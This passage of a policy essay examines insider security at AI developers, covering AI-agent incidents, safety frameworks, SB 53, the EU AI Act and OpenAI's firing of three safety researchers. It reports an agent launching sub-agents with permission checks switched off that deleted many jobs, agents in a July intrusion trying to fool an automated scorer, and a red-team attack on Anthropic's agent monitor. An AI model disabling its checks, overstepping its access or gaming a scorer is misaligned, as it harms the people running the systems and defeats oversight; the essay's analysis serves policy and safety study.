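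One such failure was a small insider incident involving AI. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents were monitored, so staff learned of the problem only from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

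The incident shows that Anthropic was far from monitoring all its internal activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor sampled 25 per cent of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents that skipped their permission checks. It also plans to extend monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and has moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

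#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability in an area such as cyberattacks, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases them. The framework treats misaligned models as a danger, but discusses safeguards against them separately from the security controls that protect model weights.

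*Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies two weaknesses in this promise. OpenAI might never test some of its internal models, such as one that researchers altered for a single experiment, and so might not know that one had reached the threshold. A model below "Critical" could also be more dangerous than anything the company sells, for instance because staff had removed its safeguards. The essay proposes that developers list all their internal models, assess what each can do and access, and protect the riskiest ones more strictly than their public products. The research model behind the July 2026 intrusion would have been an obvious candidate for this stricter protection.

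The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND security levels for models that reach particular capabilities. It also covers models that might undermine human control, but treats them as a misalignment problem. The company compares an untrusted agent to a rogue employee in its separate plan for securing agents. Of the three policies, Anthropic's most clearly treats people and AI models as the same kind of security threat.

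### California's law

Companies wrote these policies before any law required them. GovAI notes that such policies later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, therefore requires large developers to do much of what the leading ones had already said they would. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

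Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state summaries of its assessments of that internal risk, every three months by default. Carlucci and colleagues found no publicly named owner for some duties, including this one.

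SB 53 doesn't specify which insiders a company must be able to stop. A developer could publish a framework that, like ASL-3, excludes engineers with access to the weights from the threats it covers, and comply by following that framework. The law makes some promises legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the company largely decides how demanding those promises are.

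A company's public promises are not always legal duties. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that separate documents cover legal requirements that differ from the policy or go beyond it, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

The law is also about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who sold a training recipe to a rival could cost the company a lot of money without meeting that definition. Trade secret law would apply, as it did to Linwei Ding, but it punishes the thief and doesn't require the company to improve its defences.

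#### Which incidents must a company report?

SB 53's reporting rules are narrower than its rules on planning. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring counts if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

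In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested a broader rule, under which any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company, or deliberate and malicious tampering with them, would count as a critical safety incident. This seems more sensible for insider risk, because a warning that comes after stolen weights have hurt somebody is too late to prevent the harm.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the July intrusion under SB 53. The law covers unreleased models, so the research model was not exempt on that ground. But the intrusion injured nobody, and it happened during a hacking test that OpenAI could say was designed to provoke such behaviour. A regulator might answer that the test measured hacking skill and did not call for attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and the outside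 investigators found them trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

### Europe's rules and the unreleased model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones). Article 55 requires them to secure the model and its infrastructure and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The details about insiders are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show they are meeting their legal duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed.

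The Code is more explicit than SB 53 about AI insiders. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to withstand, and these must include insiders. The Code's insider threats include models that commit sabotage or copy their own weights out of the company. Its suggested defences include sandboxes for models and background checks on people who could reach the weights. A signatory should report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out, within five days of learning about it. Unlike under SB 53, this applies even if the breach hurt no one.

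However, these rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work in July. The Next Web points out that the Article 55 duties begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with its research model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

However, a few of the agents ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes to its own model as part of that model's life, so the altered version would probably still count as Sol. The same reasoning could cover the research model if OpenAI built it from the same initial training run as a product, but the company hasn't said whether it did.

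The other argument comes from the Act's preamble, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble can guide a court's interpretation, but it doesn't normally override an exemption in the law itself. The argument based on Sol therefore looks stronger, though it would make the duty to report depend on Sol's minor part in the attack. A company that ran the same test using only unreleased models might not have to report it.

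EU regulators were in talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. These talks don't commit them to either reading of the law. The regulators had little power to act when the intrusion happened, because the Act delayed enforcement of these duties until 2 August 2026, about three weeks later.

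### Who checks?

While Anthropic was preparing ASL-3, it hired outside auditors, who suggested improvements to the design. It also holds several recognised security certificates, including ISO 27001. Such certificates show that a company manages security in an organised way, but not that it could stop an engineer with access to the weights from misusing that access.

An attack by a friendly outsider is a better test. In February and March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. By August the company had fixed some of them. The public can't judge how serious the rest are, because Anthropic removed the details from its published report to keep them out of search engines and training data. The company also lists ten security controls for its model weights, but it redacted caveats about six of them without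 saying which six. Redacting them is a reasonable precaution against thieves, but readers can't tell whether the two-person approval rule, for example, has important exceptions.

Anthropic promises outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers would then see almost everything and could publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. In other cases, a review happens only if Anthropic chooses to have one or its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed one section, but Anthropic could veto publication of that review, which the formal process would not have allowed.

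Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedures. They would check, for instance, whether the company published its risk reports on time, but not whether its defences work.

The laws only partly fill this gap. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, since it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Trump administration has settled the details of cybersecurity tests for AI, but CNA reports that the tests are voluntary.

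## What does insider security cost employees and open debate?

Outside reviewers can ask a company for documents, but they often need employees to tell them which ones to request. Those employees may hesitate if the security team is watching whom they talk to. Measures against insiders can weaken the safety work they are meant to protect, and they also affect many people who have done nothing wrong. The best-known example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

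### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read the reasoning that models write down. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs, and by August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI.

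*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that work, talked to him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

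On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

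#### OpenAI's account

On 1 October OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. It also said that the firings were not about raising safety concerns, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

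KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

#### The researchers' account

All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they deny being The Information's source. Greenblatt, too, denies leaking confidential information to the site.

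The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says someone told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

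Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

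On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking to the wider safety community. They also warned that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

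#### What the two accounts leave open

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about approved channels without leaking anything, and a company can enforce that rule more harshly against someone whose views it finds inconvenient. Criticism alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals. By the researchers' own count, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, and there is no sign that the company fired most of them. Unusually close contact with outsiders is a better explanation for the dismissals of at least Korbak and Balesni, but it doesn't show that either did anything wrong.

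Balesni has since said that part of him hopes it was just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the Democrats wanted answers by 13 November.

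### Why a leak can look like safety work

Suppose an investigator finds that a researcher has sent an outsider an encrypted message about an unreleased model. The researcher may have leaked a secret to a reporter, reported a danger to the state attorney general, or answered an evaluator's question with a manager's approval. The log could look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know who received the message, what it said and what the researcher was allowed to share.

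Greenblatt's case shows how hard even the first question can be to answer. Within a few months he had publicly urged an investigation of OpenAI, worked on that investigation as METR's contractor and become a suspect in a leak inquiry. METR later hired him. Korbak's job could include messaging Greenblatt about the Hugging Face agents, but a message about Astra's design in the same chat could be a serious breach.

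Disappearing messages make this worse because they delete evidence that might have cleared the employee. Korbak says they are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. They keep messages from someone who steals a phone, but an investigator may reasonably wonder what was deleted.

Astra's design is a trade secret, but it also affects whether people can supervise the model. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence", one of the technical changes in Astra, on oversight. An employee who discussed that question with an outside expert could be doing useful safety research while also giving away a competitive advantage.

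### What whistleblower law protects

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said after the dismissals that California law protects employees who go to the government or raise a problem inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as adding that sharing information with outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection.

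| Recipient | Protection in California |
|---|---|
| Attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, for the reports described below |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, for the same reports |
| An outside evaluator | No |
| A reporter or a competitor | No |

Before SB 53, California protected employees who reported violations of the law. This did little for employees worried about AI, because many of the dangers that concern researchers aren't illegal. SB 53 added protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to prove it.

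This extra protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could take this to mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The extra protection doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators. Any employee can still safely report that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by publishing a false statement about its safety measures.

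If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Courts must also consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant a temporary order, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The state's own penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

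The law probably protects what the three researchers said inside OpenAI more than anything they told Greenblatt. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If a court decided that he had reported a specific catastrophic danger to them, OpenAI would have to justify his dismissal on independent grounds. But a general warning that a type of design is hard to monitor might not be specific enough.

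AI employees have asked for broader protection. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections*, 2024), a protection SB 53 does not include.

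A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, so it could help someone worried about insider theft. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

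### Personnel records and suspicion by nationality

Computer logs show what someone did but give little evidence of why. Some security researchers therefore propose combining them with personnel data, such as travel, performance reviews, pay and missed promotions. A system could then monitor file copying more closely when an employee has just had a bad review, or temporarily reduce someone's access when their trust score has fallen.

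When someone resigns, the security team has good reason to search the last few weeks of that person's logs, as Linwei Ding's case suggests. A permanent risk score is much harder to justify. Companies rarely report insider incidents, so the known culprits may not resemble the unknown ones. Carelessness also causes more incidents than malice does, and a missed promotion does little to predict who will send a file to the wrong address.

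Such a score could also discourage people from seeking help. An employee with debts or depression is less likely to tell a manager if they might lose their access as a result. The company would then miss the early warning that makes staff support useful as a defence.

Travel records can also stand in for nationality. An engineer who visits parents in Shanghai every year would look riskier than one who goes to Hawaii. A system that learned from past prosecutions would probably reinforce this, since investigators look hardest at cases with a foreign connection. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but a score can have that effect even if nationality isn't one of its inputs.

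Even a real difference in theft rates between groups would do little to justify monitoring employees by nationality. Imagine a company with 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them foreign nationals, and four thieves, two of whom are foreign. A foreign employee would be three times as likely as an American to be a thief. But a company that watched only foreign staff would put 998 innocent people under suspicion and miss half the thieves. Looking for suspicious conduct is fairer and more useful. Ding had an undeclared company, and someone else was using his badge, both of which would have been suspicious whatever his nationality.

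### What restricted information costs research

RAND's advice to divide secrets between teams makes work harder for safety researchers, who often need to know how a model works before they can judge whether anyone can monitor it. Balesni could raise his concerns about new designs in a Slack channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist. If information had been strictly divided between teams, he might never have learned enough to object.

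There is little public evidence that insider security harms employees or open debate inside AI companies. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 had information that the leaders handling the July incident lacked, but nobody has shown that secrecy rules were the reason.

The effect on outside evaluators is clearer. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep evaluators from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

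Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The agreement excludes model architecture, so METR can test how a model behaves but may have to rely on Anthropic's word about whether the design hides some of the model's reasoning. The dismissed researchers had been raising this kind of question at OpenAI.

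Fear can stop people from sharing information even when the rules allow it. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This account is secondhand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but it's plausible. If employees are afraid to talk, an auditor with excellent access to documents could still miss a problem that every engineer on a project knows about.

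### The security team's reply

Security staff can fairly answer that a well-meant disclosure can still do harm. A researcher who decides alone that a secret is harmless may be wrong, and the person who receives it may pass it on or have their phone hacked. Spying on companies also happens, or is at least credibly alleged. OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room the day before it dismissed the researchers, though nothing public connects the device to the dismissals.

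Secrecy can also serve safety. After The Information's story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak detailing how such models work could help competitors copy them.

A company may also have good reasons to say little about why it fired someone. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that the company may face legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining the firings. But these obstacles justify public silence much better than they justify refusing to give the employee a written explanation, and the three researchers say they never received one.

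### Clearer rules and limits on investigators

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic has a fairly clear rule of this kind. Its employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A clear rule protects employees and makes it much easier for investigators to recognise a forbidden disclosure.

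METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews would be most useful if the company promised not to search for the source of any criticism in METR's findings.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly, leaving out any director or officer whom the report accuses. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024. But an employee who uses such a channel from a work laptop may leave a record in the logs that the insider risk team searches. The channel therefore needs a separate operator, and investigators should have no access to its traffic.

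Investigators need limits too, because they can read employees' messages and end their careers. A company could apply least privilege to investigators by opening personnel records only for a named case, requiring a second person's approval, and keeping a log of their searches that they can't edit. Personal phones deserve even more protection because they hold medical, family and perhaps legal messages. An outside lawyer could examine the phone and pass on only what concerns the suspected leak. That would be slower than asking the employee to unlock it in a meeting, but the company could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems while it waited.
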